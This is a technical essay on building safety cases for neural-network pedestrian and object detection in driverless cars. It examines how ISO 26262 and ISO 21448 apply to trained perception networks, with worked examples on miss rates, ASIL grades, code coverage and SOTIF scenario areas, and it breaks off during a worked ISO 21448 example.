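# Safety arguments for machine-learning perception in automated driving: what a safety case must show and where ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 fall short

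## Perception networks, the two standards and the safety case

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole task of driving, with no human driver, under stated conditions. Those conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the system is built. The vehicle finds other road users and the surface it may use largely with deep neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. These networks make mistakes, some of which can kill people, so a maker that wants to put such a vehicle on the road has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document containing this argument is called a safety case. Two international standards shape it. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers functions that fall short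 even though nothing has broken.

### What a perception network produces

A perception network turns data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) or radar into a description of the surroundings. In object detection, that description is a list of labelled boxes. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for road signs. The detector first marks the regions of the image that seem to contain an object and stores each as four numbers that fix the corners of a box. A classifier then gives each box a label, such as "car" or a particular traffic sign. Detectors for driving often also give each object's distance, size in metres and heading.

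The drivable area is the part of the scene that the vehicle can physically and legally drive on at that moment. Networks that find it usually use segmentation, because a road surface lacks the clear edges that suit a bounding box. Segmentation assigns every pixel of the image to a class such as road, kerb or pavement, but some pixels classed as road may not be drivable, such as those in a lane closed off by cones. An occupancy grid instead divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and gives each a probability that something is in it. A grid can register an overturned trailer for which the detector has no label, but a plain grid doesn't record what the object is or where it may move next.

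None of these outputs controls the car directly. In the design that Paterson and colleagues describe, detections from the camera and other sensors go into a database of objects. Tracking software links the boxes from one image to the next, works out where each object is heading, and merges or drops entries because the database has limited room. A planner then uses the database to choose a manoeuvre, and the brakes, accelerator and steering carry it out. Tracking hides many detection errors. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) assumes a camera that delivers 30 images a second. At that rate, missing a pedestrian in one image hardly matters. If the system misses the same pedestrian for two seconds, a car at 60 km/h travels 33 metres before the planner has any reason to brake.

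### Training, and the errors that remain

Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians with example images instead of a written description. People label the images by hand to make a training set of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y the correct answer. Engineers assume that some unknown function f produced the answers, so that y = f(x). Training searches for a function h close to f by adjusting the network's parameters, often many millions of numbers, to reduce a "loss" that measures how far h(x) is from y. The goal is generalisation, meaning that h also does well on images that were not in the training set.

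A reviewer of conventional braking software can trace a requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, but no line of a trained network deals with pedestrians. The training examples take the place of a detailed specification, so whatever they omit is missing from the specification too. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the electric scooter, which nobody foresaw and many data sets lack. A detector trained on those data sets will generally label the rider a pedestrian, though the rider moves much faster than one. Testers also cannot try every input. A single high-definition camera frame holds more than six million values, and Abrecht and colleagues call the space of possible functions from images to pixel labels too vast to analyse exhaustively. Testers can only run the network on a sample of images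 and count its mistakes.

A misperception is any output that differs from the true scene. Missing a pedestrian is a false negative, and reporting one who isn't there is a false positive. The output can also give an object the wrong position or label. Paterson and colleagues mention that a detector could place a sign meant for traffic leaving a motorway on the main carriageway, or confuse a 30 mph limit with 60. False positives are dangerous too, because a car that stops for a nonexistent object may be hit from behind. For stop signs on the vehicle's path, Paterson and colleagues require a correct detection in 95% of the frames within 80 metres of the sign, and a chance of a phantom sign below 1% in each frame. At 30 frames a second, a detector at that 1% limit would produce about 18 phantom signs a minute, so the limit makes sense only if the tracker discards brief detections.

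A detector attaches a confidence score to each box, and engineers choose the score below which the system ignores it. Lowering this threshold reduces missed people but increases false alarms. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and researchers often quote the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of permitted false alarms per image. Gauerhof and colleagues, at the supplier Bosch and the University of York, measured a rate of 29% over all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall for a network they had trained on JAAD, a public collection of street videos. The rate was 8% for fully visible people between 100 and 200 pixels tall, 47% for fully visible people between 50 and 75 pixels, and 62% for people in the smaller range with more than three quarters of the body hidden. The network was an experimental one from 2020, and newer detectors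 miss fewer people. The pattern matters more than the absolute rates because small figures in the image are mostly distant pedestrians, for whom there is still time to brake gently.

### Faults and insufficiencies

If the chip in a camera fails and the image freezes, a pedestrian who steps out a second later won't appear in the network's input. This malfunction is a matter of functional safety, which ISO 26262 defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers know how to deal with such failures. They list the ways the chip can fail, add a check that detects a frozen image, and make the vehicle fall back on another sensor or pull over.

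Now suppose the chip works correctly. The sun is low behind the pedestrian, the camera delivers the washed-out image that any camera of its type would deliver, and the network outputs no box. Nothing has failed, but the car does not brake. Such events fall under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, which describes them as a chain of cause and effect (ISO, 2022). A functional insufficiency, here the network's weakness with backlit figures, lies dormant until a triggering condition, here the low sun, activates it. The result is an output insufficiency, the missing box, which can lead to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Abrecht and colleagues add a link at the start of the chain, the reason the network has the weakness. In the low-sun case, a likely reason is the training data, since Gauerhof and colleagues found that the JAAD dataset does not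 cover different positions of the sun.

Which standard applies depends on the cause of a hazard. ISO 26262 covers random hardware failures and systematic faults in the hardware or software of electrical and electronic systems, and its Automotive Safety Integrity Levels set how rigorous development must be. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, explicitly including those of algorithms based on artificial intelligence. Both standards deal with foreseeable misuse, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on the vehicle's software. A missed pedestrian falls under ISO 26262 if a memory error corrupted one of the network's parameters, but under ISO 21448 if the parameters are exactly those that training produced. ISO acknowledges that an insufficiency could be read as a systematic fault. It keeps the two separate because work under ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and looks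 for departures from it. For a trained network, that assumption is in doubt.

Both standards are voluntary, but they have indirect force because regulators use their concepts and courts can treat a recognised standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done. Both are also being revised. According to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, work on a new ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025. ISO's revision of ISO 26262 was at a preparatory stage in March 2026.

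### Absence of unreasonable risk

Both standards define safety in terms of unreasonable risk, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), from the company that runs driverless taxis, puts avoiding that risk at the centre of both. ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Risk is unreasonable when people judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". That definition contains no number, so a manufacturer working under ISO 21448 has to supply one, or a qualitative substitute, as an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that the system must not exceed. ISO's example is a rate of one accident per X kilometres, taken from traffic statistics, with X left unspecified.

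Regulators have been a little more definite. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the UN rule for vehicles whose driver must take over on request with the European Union's rule for vehicles that need no such driver. Neither rule defines risk, but both define unreasonable risk as a level of risk to occupants and other road users above that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. This benchmark is stricter than the average driver, since accident statistics include drunk and distracted drivers. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). These rules set a similar benchmark. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports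 that makers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and that its driving must match or exceed that of a competent human.

Safety is thus judged against an accepted level of risk. Nolte and colleagues point out that developers have to balance safety against mobility, so they can reduce the risk but never remove it. A car that crawled past every parked van would hit fewer people but be of little use. Every detector misses some pedestrians, so the maker of a perception network has to claim that the remaining misses, together with whatever the rest of the vehicle does about them, leave the risk below the accepted level. *Risk Management Core*, a 2023 proposal for representing risk explicitly in automated driving, has developers compare the remaining risk with the accepted risk and then set out the claims, strategies and evidence behind their conclusion.

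### The safety case as a tree

Paterson and colleagues define a safety case as a body of evidence joined to a clear and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Regulators of nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control have long required safety cases. Engineers often draw them in Goal Structuring Notation, which puts a claim (a "goal") in a rectangle, the reasoning that splits it into smaller claims (a "strategy") in a parallelogram, and a piece of evidence (a "solution") in a circle. Side boxes hold the context and the assumptions. The author keeps splitting claims until each is small enough for a test report or an analysis to support it.

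Here is a small tree for the claim that a vehicle brakes for pedestrians. Its top and the branch about the detector are based on an example by Gauerhof and colleagues, and the other branches are illustrative.

- Claim: the vehicle brakes for pedestrians at crossings on UK roads, in daylight, at up to 60 km/h.
  - Argument: every link between the pedestrian and the brakes does its part, and the vehicle copes when a link breaks.
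    - Claim: the planner orders braking whenever its input shows a pedestrian on or near the crossing. Evidence: simulations and test-track runs.
    - Claim: the brakes stop the car within the distance that the planner assumes. Evidence: brake tests on dry and damp roads.
    - Claim: after a camera or computer failure the vehicle comes to a safe stop. Evidence: tests in which engineers cause such failures on purpose.
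    - Claim: when the vehicle is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector finds the pedestrians on it or within a metre of it, places them to within 50 centimetres, and misses none in more than one frame in five.
      - Argument: the network had suitable examples, and it performs on new ones.
        - Claim: the images cover the crossings, people, light and weather of the operational design domain. Evidence: an audit of the data set.
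        - Claim: the trained network meets the limits on images from outside the training set, in every one of those conditions. Evidence: test results, split by distance, light and how much of the person is hidden.

The numbers in a claim need as much support as the claim itself. Gauerhof and colleagues derive the 50 metres from a car that travels at 60 km/h and slows by 20 km/h each second. Such a car stops in three seconds and covers 25 metres while braking. The other 25 metres equal a second and a half of travel at 60 km/h, which would be a sensible allowance for detecting and deciding, though the paper's derivation does not mention one. An assessor should ask where the extra 25 metres came from, because the total distance determines how small a pedestrian can appear in the image when the network must detect them.

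Gauerhof and colleagues report that their example failed at the lowest level. JAAD's videos come from North America and Eastern Europe, so the British pelican crossing does not appear. They contain no fog, nobody running and nobody with an umbrella, and most of the pedestrians are much closer to the car than 50 metres. The researchers could not test whether the network missed at most one frame in five, because they lacked the software to follow each person from frame to frame. They concluded that a public data set of this kind cannot satisfy the requirements. A manufacturer with its own fleet can collect better data. The exercise also shows why explicit claims are useful, since without them 82,000 labelled images might have seemed enough.

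The branch about camera failures is easier to finish than the network's branch, because engineers can list the ways a chip breaks and provoke each one, but they have no such list of the ways a person can appear at a crossing. The claims above the network's branch still depend on it, so the manufacturer has to know how often, and in which conditions, the network may fail before the top claim becomes false. It also needs evidence strong enough to persuade someone outside the company that the network stays within those limits.

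## What ISO 26262 requires and where it fails for a trained network

ISO 26262 prescribes how carefully engineers must develop software, requiring more care as the danger grows, but it sets no limit on how often the software may fail. Carmakers expect their suppliers to work this way, according to Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*. A network that finds pedestrians therefore has to pass through a process that ISO designed for handwritten code. The first edition dates from 2011, and the second, from 2018, is still in force.

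### From a hazard to a grade

The process begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the ways a function could malfunction, pair each with the driving situations where that would matter, and give every combination three ratings. Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4, with E4 given to situations that come up on almost every drive. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, with C3 meaning that fewer than nine in ten drivers or other people on the scene could prevent the harm.

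A table in Part 3 of the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. If the three digits add up to ten, the level is ASIL D; nine gives C, eight B and seven A. A lower sum, or a zero in any rating, gives "QM" (quality management), which means that ordinary quality control is enough.

A company might rate the hazard "the vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian" as follows. The ratings are illustrative, since each company makes its own.

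| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town street with people crossing, no driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| The same street, with an attentive driver who can brake | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Fast rural road where people seldom cross, no driver | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |

A person hit on the rural road is at least as likely to die, but the situation is rare, which lowers the grade. The same braking function serves both roads, so it must meet the higher grade. Part 3 tells engineers not to lower a grade by dividing situations into narrow cases ("a person crosses from the left, in rain, at dusk"), each of which is rare.

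An attentive driver lowers the required integrity level by one in this table. Citing earlier work, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) point out in *Automotive safety and machine learning* that the driver is part of the safety concept in conventional cars, and that a driverless car loses this protection. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes supplementing controllability with two properties, transferability and predictability, and reporting the evidence for them separately for each portion of the operational design domain.

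Every hazard with an ASIL leads to a safety goal, a requirement on the whole vehicle that inherits the hazard's ASIL. In the example, the goal is that the vehicle brakes in time for any person in its path, at ASIL D. Engineers break the goal down into functional requirements, then technical requirements on particular subsystems, and finally hardware and software requirements. These requirements inherit the goal's ASIL. If a camera network is the only component that finds pedestrians, its requirement to report them is therefore ASIL D.

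### Rigour in place of a failure rate

Part 6 of the standard covers software and follows the V-model, a development process drawn as a V. On the left side, engineers write the software's safety requirements, design an architecture that meets them, and design and code the individual units, verifying the result of each step against the step before. On the right side, they test the units, then the units working together, then the complete software against the safety requirements. In the safety case, they can then trace any piece of code back to the hazard that made it necessary.

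Part 6 has tables of techniques for each step. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 of them, including coding rules, design notations, reviews, run-time error detection and tests. ISO marks each technique as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each ASIL, and a company must justify leaving out a highly recommended one. For example, the only error-handling technique that ISO highly recommends at ASIL C is graceful degradation, in which the system keeps running with reduced functions. At ASIL D it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, in which a second channel does the same job.

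Salay and Czarnecki summarise the reasoning as the principle that if engineers develop software with adequate rigour, the remaining risk from software failures is acceptable. Nobody has to measure the software's failure rate. This makes sense for handwritten code, where a bug is a definite mistake that a reviewer can find and a programmer can remove permanently. A trained network has an error rate even when nobody has made a mistake. A team could carefully carry out every step in Part 6 and still end up with a detector that misses 8% of clearly visible pedestrians, the rate Gauerhof and colleagues measured on one group of test images. More rigour would document these misses better but would not necessarily reduce them.

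### How many of the techniques carry over

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) is the most cited attempt to apply Part 6 to machine learning. It counts 75 techniques, eight fewer than the later report, probably because it leaves out the eight topics for coding guidelines. Of the 75, 34 concern the software unit, the level at which a trained network would replace a piece of code. The paper sorts these 34 into three classes. Some work on a network unchanged, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range, or fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break links or alter weights. Others need adapting. A walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together, makes little sense when the "code" is millions of numbers. About 40% don't apply at all, such as the rule against using the same variable name twice, which has no counterpart in a trained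 model.

Most of the techniques in the lost 40% are style rules for languages such as C, and losing them does little harm because a network doesn't need variable names. Salay and colleagues suggest that ISO should specify the purpose of each rule, in this case clarity for human readers, and leave the means open. The more serious problem is that they found most of the highly recommended techniques that apply unchanged belong to the lower ASILs, while a pedestrian detector needs the highest.

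The count also gives equal weight to a naming convention and to a test against requirements. Salay and Czarnecki corrected for this in 2018 by looking only at verification and testing, which they call the "heart and soul" of safety assurance. They gave each highly recommended technique a weight of two and each recommended one a weight of one, then calculated the share of the total weight that remains usable under two conditions. If the component has no specification but people can read its inner workings, 50% of verification and 52% of testing remain. If it has a specification but nobody can read its inner workings, 26% of verification and 97% of testing remain.

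Both conditions apply to a deep network that detects pedestrians, but the researchers did not score that combination. The share of usable techniques cannot be higher than the lower of the two separate shares, so at most about a quarter of the verification techniques and half of the testing techniques remain usable. Two researchers produced these figures by going through a list and judging what each technique needs, so the figures are only as reliable as their judgement.

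Other readers have been somewhat more optimistic. According to the 2017 analysis, seven of the techniques that ISO 26262 highly recommends at ASIL D need adapting, and Henriksson and colleagues asked two functional-safety experts how to adapt them. The experts agreed on shifting requirements from the finished network towards its architecture and training. Two interviews, of 48 and 30 minutes, are a thin basis for revising a standard, and the researchers themselves call their results initial. Radlak and colleagues, from the safety consultancy exida, take the 2017 analysis to mean that 70% of the highly recommended unit techniques are usable, directly or after adaptation. They add that nobody has checked how well these techniques catch the errors that networks make, an objection that applies to every such count.

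All of this work refers to the 2011 edition. The main changes that ISO (2018) lists for the second edition include requirements for trucks and motorcycles, guidance on semiconductors and references to cyber security, but not machine learning. A recount would change the percentages slightly because ISO rearranged some tables, but the coding rules and coverage measures that fit networks worst are still there. ISO reviewed Part 6 in 2024 and confirmed it without change.

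### A hazard without a malfunction

The 2017 analysis identifies five problem areas in the standard: the definition of a hazard, the analysis of faults, the use of training sets, the use of one network for an entire software system, and the unit techniques just discussed. ISO 26262 restricts hazards to harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item". Salay and colleagues give the example of a driver who overestimates the steering assistance and stops watching the road, and who may come to harm although the assistance works as designed. An analysis that lists only malfunctions would also omit the risk to backlit pedestrians. The 2017 analysis recommended a wider definition, but the 2018 edition of the standard keeps the old one.

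Fault analysis is less of a problem for a trained network. Networks can have faults of their own, such as an unsuitable arrangement of layers or a training set with wrong labels, and Salay and colleagues want ISO to require tools that look for them. But these faults all show up as a wrong output for some input, and engineers already know how to analyze what a wrong output would do to the vehicle. The existing analysis of failures and their effects therefore applies to a network as it does to any other software.

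The researchers see no such solution for a single network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands, because it has no separate components to verify. They recommend that ISO not encourage this design. The 2018 report assumes that networks serve as individual components in an architecture that people designed.

### The missing definition of a pedestrian

Verification under Part 6 means comparing a result with its specification, so the specification has to be complete. Salay and colleagues, following earlier work by Spanfelner and others, argue that no list of rules can fully specify a category such as "pedestrian", because people recognise it partly by rules and partly by familiarity with examples. That is also why engineers use machine learning for the task. The training set that stands in for the specification covers only the images in it. Training does not count as verification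 either, because it fits the network to the examples, so good results on them are expected and are little evidence of how the network will perform on others.

Salay and Czarnecki propose that engineers write down as much of a specification as they can, using necessary and sufficient conditions. For example, being less than about eight feet tall is a necessary condition for being a pedestrian, so a detector that reports a ten-foot pedestrian is wrong. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian, so that description is a sufficient condition. It isn't a necessary one, because a person in a wheelchair is also a pedestrian. Engineers can use such conditions to check the training data, steer the training, test the finished network, and catch some of its errors on the road.

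The height limit excludes very little, since dogs, bins and most cars are also under eight feet. The condition about limbs is hard to apply because a program must first find legs and arms in the image, and "leg" is as hard to define as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest describing bodies with jointed wire-frame models instead, but such models also learn partly from examples.

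Engineers can also use a condition that requires no definitions. Let F be the detector, I an image, and g an operation that should not change the answer, such as adding snow to the scene. The detector should then satisfy F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I. They can test this on any number of unlabelled images. But the condition only requires consistency, so a detector that never reports a person also satisfies it.

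The 2018 report accordingly rewrites the requirement on software specifications so that engineers state the strongest partial specification they can find and separately specify the training and test data, with better coverage of the more dangerous inputs. It also requires engineers, at the start of development, to program any safety requirement they can specify completely rather than use machine learning. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot be specified completely, so it is assigned to a network. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" must be programmed, according to Salay and Czarnecki, because radar or lidar with ordinary signal processing can do it.

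The obstacle requirement is also stricter, since anything that detects all obstacles detects all pedestrians. It is useful where the vehicle only has to avoid hitting things, but less so where the vehicle has to predict what an object will do next. It is also harder to specify than the example suggests, because a drifting plastic bag returns lidar echoes too but should not trigger an emergency stop on a busy road.

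### Full code coverage from one image

Code coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests has run. Part 6 lists three measures of it for unit tests. Statement coverage counts the statements that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision in the code. Modified condition/decision coverage, the most demanding measure, also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. ISO highly recommends it at ASIL D. Coverage is informative for handwritten code because programmers usually write a separate branch for each special case, so if the tests never ran the branch for wet roads, the program's behaviour on wet roads is untested.

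A network keeps its special cases somewhere else. In a typical layer, each unit i takes the inputs x₁, x₂, … and computes a sum,

s_i = b_i + w_i1·x₁ + w_i2·x₂ + …

where the b and w are numbers that training has set. The unit then outputs s_i if it is positive and zero otherwise. The program for this consists of a loop around one line that multiplies and adds, followed by one decision: is the sum below zero? Take a layer with two units, both with b = 0, and the input (1, 2). If the weights of one unit are 1 and −1, its sum is −1 and it outputs zero. If the weights of the other are 0.5 and 1, its sum is 2.5 and it outputs 2.5. A single input has now run every line and produced both outcomes of the only decision. Since that decision contains just one condition, the strictest of the three measures is at 100% as well.

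A real detector makes this decision millions of times for each image, so almost any photograph gives full coverage. The same photograph would also give full coverage of a network with random weights, which cannot recognise anything. The code around the network does have meaningful branches, for instance where it discards duplicate boxes, and the coverage measures are still useful there.

Henriksson and colleagues call full branch coverage irrelevant for a neural network. They would rather know how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Their paper also lists branch coverage among the items that current tools already handle, which is true in the sense that the tools will report 100%.

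### Retraining and the loss of earlier evidence

When engineers find a bug in the brake controller's code, they correct a few lines, identify the other functions that depend on them, and retest those functions. Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers supporting processes of this kind, including change management. The approach relies on the rest of the program staying the same.

Suppose engineers find the detector weak on electric scooters, add 5,000 scooter images to the training set and train again. Every one of the network's millions of parameters may change. Salay and colleagues call this instability. Training adjusts the parameters through small local improvements, and many different settings are about equally good, so two runs may end with different settings even on identical data. The new network's internal structure may have nothing in common with the old one's, although the two behave alike on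 most images. Whatever engineers had learned from studying the inside of the old network no longer applies.

They can rerun the old tests with little effort if they have kept the images, but they cannot limit the testing to scooters, because a network whose average improves from 20 missed people per thousand to 15 may still miss a few that the old network found. The average will not show which ones. After each retraining, they have to renew every part of the safety case that depends on the network's behaviour, which becomes a permanent task for a fleet that receives regular updates.

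### What still holds: hardware, ordinary code and tools

Much of the standard remains useful, including its hardware requirements. Under Clause 9 of Part 5, random hardware failures should violate an ASIL D safety goal less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour of operation, or about once among 10,000 cars that each drive for 10,000 hours. For ASIL C and B the figure is 10⁻⁷. Companies may also derive their target from field data on trusted designs. A memory error that corrupts a network's weights belongs in this calculation, like any other memory error.

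At 30 images a second, a camera delivers 108,000 images an hour. If a person were in view the whole time, a detector with an 8% miss rate would fail in 8,640 of them, while a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour allows about one failure in ten trillion images. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly a trillion, but they measure different things, because a single missed image doesn't stop the car from braking. If braking fails only after a full second of misses, the detector has to miss 30 images in a row. The chance of that would be 0.08³⁰, or about 10⁻³³, if misses were independent. They are not, because the conditions that cause a miss, such as a person standing against the sun, persist from one image to the next.

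The relevant rate is therefore that of lasting misses. If a car has to brake for ten people an hour and the detector persistently misses one person in a million, the failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times the hardware target. The car could still meet that target, the most demanding number in ISO 26262, because it covers only random hardware failures and excludes the network's learned errors.

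Part 6 also applies in full to the ordinary software around and beneath the network, including the inference code, which does the network's arithmetic, and the code that prepares the camera image. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a battery-charge estimator, keeps such pre-processing under ISO 26262 even when it forms part of an AI system. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the standard's requirements at the software level include software safety requirements, verification of each unit, integration tests and tests of the embedded software. Part 6 is good at finding ordinary bugs, such as an inference program that reads past the end of its memory.

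Part 8 adds requirements on confidence in software tools, which matter more than usual here because tools produce the network. A converter that rounds the weights to fit a small chip may change some of the outputs. Engineers can check for this by running the original and converted networks on the same images. Henriksson and colleagues want additional requirements on the test cases for such comparisons.

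### Splitting a requirement over two channels

ISO 26262 allows engineers to meet a demanding requirement with two channels developed to less demanding requirements, provided that each channel alone can fulfil the original requirement and the two are sufficiently independent. Under Part 9, an ASIL D requirement may be split into C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. If QM counts as zero, A as one and so on up to D as four, the two grades always add up to the original. Engineers write the original grade in brackets, as in "B(D)", and the hardware as a whole must still meet the ASIL D target.

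This rule, ASIL decomposition, lowers the rigour that each channel needs, but the safety goal stays at D. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) is misleading when it says that the rule reduces "overall system safety requirements".

For perception, the obvious ASIL decomposition is B plus B, with a camera network in one channel and a lidar network in the other. This helps little with the problems above, because a network at ASIL B still lacks a specification and still reaches full code coverage with one image. Decomposition also concerns the rigour of development and gives no rule for combining the miss rates of two detectors. Whether the two networks are independent is also hard to determine.

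The D plus QM decomposition is more promising. The network carries no ASIL, and a programmed obstacle detector, which engineers can specify and verify in the usual way, carries ASIL D. Salay and Czarnecki call this a safety envelope. The network may improve the driving, for example by anticipating what a pedestrian will do, but safety depends only on the programmed detector, which must notice every person in time. Programmed detectors generally can't do this reliably without also stopping for phantom obstacles, which is a large part of why manufacturers use networks. The envelope therefore works best at short range and low speed, where the sensor data are clearest.

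### The reply that the standard was never meant for this

Defenders of ISO 26262 can point to the first page of the 2011 edition, which states that the standard "does not address the nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems, even where separate performance standards exist (ISO, 2011). A detector that misses backlit people has a problem of nominal performance. On this view, the complaint about the definition of a hazard faults ISO 26262 for omitting a problem that is outside its scope and that ISO 21448 was written to cover.

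Radlak and colleagues go further and argue for keeping the ISO 26262 process for machine learning itself. A new standard would take years to write and might contradict the existing ones. Networks run on safety-related hardware beside other safety-related software, so engineers have to integrate and test them together anyway. ISO 26262 is also loose enough to accommodate new methods, since it lists techniques such as fault injection without specifying exactly how to perform them. Their proposal assigns each machine-learning activity to a document that ISO 26262 already requires, beginning in the concept phase, before anybody chooses a network. They illustrate it with a lane-detection system. A company that omits a required document must argue why it is unnecessary.

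The reply answers the complaint about hazards but not those about specifications, coverage and retraining, because these arise within the standard's own scope. Once the hazard analysis has given a network an ASIL D requirement, Part 6 requires verification against a specification that nobody can write, and excluding nominal performance doesn't remove that requirement. Radlak and colleagues leave the performance level and the pass/fail criteria outside their proposal, so it tells a company where to record the miss rate but not what rate is acceptable. They also mention other researchers' list of 1,470 separate hazards for computer vision algorithms, which gives some idea of how much a company would have to document.

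In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki found that the draft of ISO 21448 did not fill this gap at the software level either. The draft dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and in whole-vehicle tests, but had no counterpart to the requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262.

### The third edition

Work on a third edition formally began on 21 October 2024, according to *ISO/DIS 26262-2*, the German standards body DIN's page for the part on managing functional safety. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened twelve-week ballots on the draft international standards for Part 5 (hardware), Part 8 (supporting processes) and Part 10 (guidelines), so national bodies can vote until early January 2027. Part 6 is probably being balloted too, since ISO published all the earlier parts as a set, but the ISO records for the other three parts do not cover it. Publication before the end of 2027 now looks possible if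 the vote goes well. *Automotive Standards Update*, from the training firm Omnex, had forecast the draft for the last quarter of 2027 and publication for the second quarter of 2028.

The plans for machine learning are modest. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), written when preparations had just started, mentions three: tailoring Part 6 to machine learning, extending Part 6's annex on software configuration, and adding guidance on training data. The annex is a natural place to start because it covers data that change a program's behaviour without changing its code, as a network's weights do.

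Ward (2024) asked in *Evolution of Functional Safety* how ISO 26262 could stay aligned with the separate, fast-changing documents on AI and automated driving. ISO has since published one of them, ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024). Omnex reports about 300 comments on the first draft of Part 6 of ISO 26262, more than on any other part. It still lists the validation of machine learning, including training data and the drift of networks over time, among the gaps the committees have to close.

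The standard's scope is not about to change. The drafts now under ballot still state that the document "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems". Even with good guidance on training data, the third edition would cover how to develop a pedestrian detector carefully but leave to ISO 21448 the question of how many pedestrians the finished detector may miss.

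## What ISO 21448 adds and what it leaves open

ISO 21448 leaves the manufacturer to decide how many misses are tolerable, and gives a procedure for making and defending that decision. ISO published the first full edition in June 2022, replacing a 2019 specification written mainly for driver assistance and emergency braking. It widened the scope to all levels of driving automation, revised the definitions and added a clause on the period after release.

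### The four areas

In ISO's vocabulary, a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, such as a person stepping off the kerb and crossing in front of an approaching car. The standard divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them.

| Area | Known to the developers | Hazardous | Example for a car with a camera network |
|---|---|---|---|
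| 1 | yes | no | A pedestrian crosses at noon, and tests show that the car brakes |
| 2 | yes | yes | Someone pushes a bicycle across a dim street, and tests show that the network often misses them |
| 3 | no | yes | Someone crosses under a large rain cape; no developer has thought of this, and the network would miss them |
| 4 | no | no | Someone crosses on a unicycle; no developer has thought of this, but the network would find them |

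The process aims to shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the risk left in them is acceptable. Area 2 shrinks when engineers change the vehicle so that it copes with a scenario, which then moves to Area 1. Area 3 shrinks when someone discovers one of its scenarios, which then moves to Area 2, or when a general improvement, such as better headlights, happens to make undiscovered scenarios harmless.

The size of an area is best understood as the risk in it rather than the number of scenarios. Let p(s) be how often scenario s comes up per hour of driving, and h(s) the probability that it ends in harm of a given severity. In simplified form, the remaining risk is

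R = Σ p(s)·h(s) over Area 2 + Σ p(s)·h(s) over Area 3

Engineers can estimate the first sum from tests and traffic data, but they can't list the terms of the second, because Area 3 contains only hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet.

### One case from specification to release

Suppose a company develops a driverless car for lit town streets, by day and by night, at up to 50 km/h. At first the car detects people using only a neural network that processes camera images. One night somebody pushes a bicycle across the road between two street lamps. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

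Under Clause 5, the team specifies the function by describing what the vehicle does and where, how its parts work together, and the known limits of its sensors. The vehicle-level specification requires the car to give way to anyone on the carriageway, but the requirements on the network list classes such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and a person wheeling a bicycle fits neither well. ISO calls such a gap an insufficiency of specification, and gives the example of an uncommon road sign omitted from the specification. A limit of technical capability, such as the camera's noisy image in dim light, is a performance insufficiency. Both are functional insufficiencies.

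Clause 6 of ISO 21448 covers hazard identification. The hazard here is that the car keeps driving towards a person in its path. The team sets an acceptance criterion for the risk that may remain, instead of assigning an ASIL.

Under Clause 7 of ISO 21448, the team looks for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. It asks what could make the network miss a person and suspects darkness combined with a bicycle frame that hides the person's legs. The standard calls this a "potential" triggering condition until the team has established that it can set off the hazardous reaction. The team replays night recordings and finds that the network reliably reports such a person only within 20 metres. At 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres in the second before the brakes act, and needs another 16 metres to stop at a deceleration of 6 m/s². It would need to detect the person at 30 metres, so the car's response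 is unacceptable.

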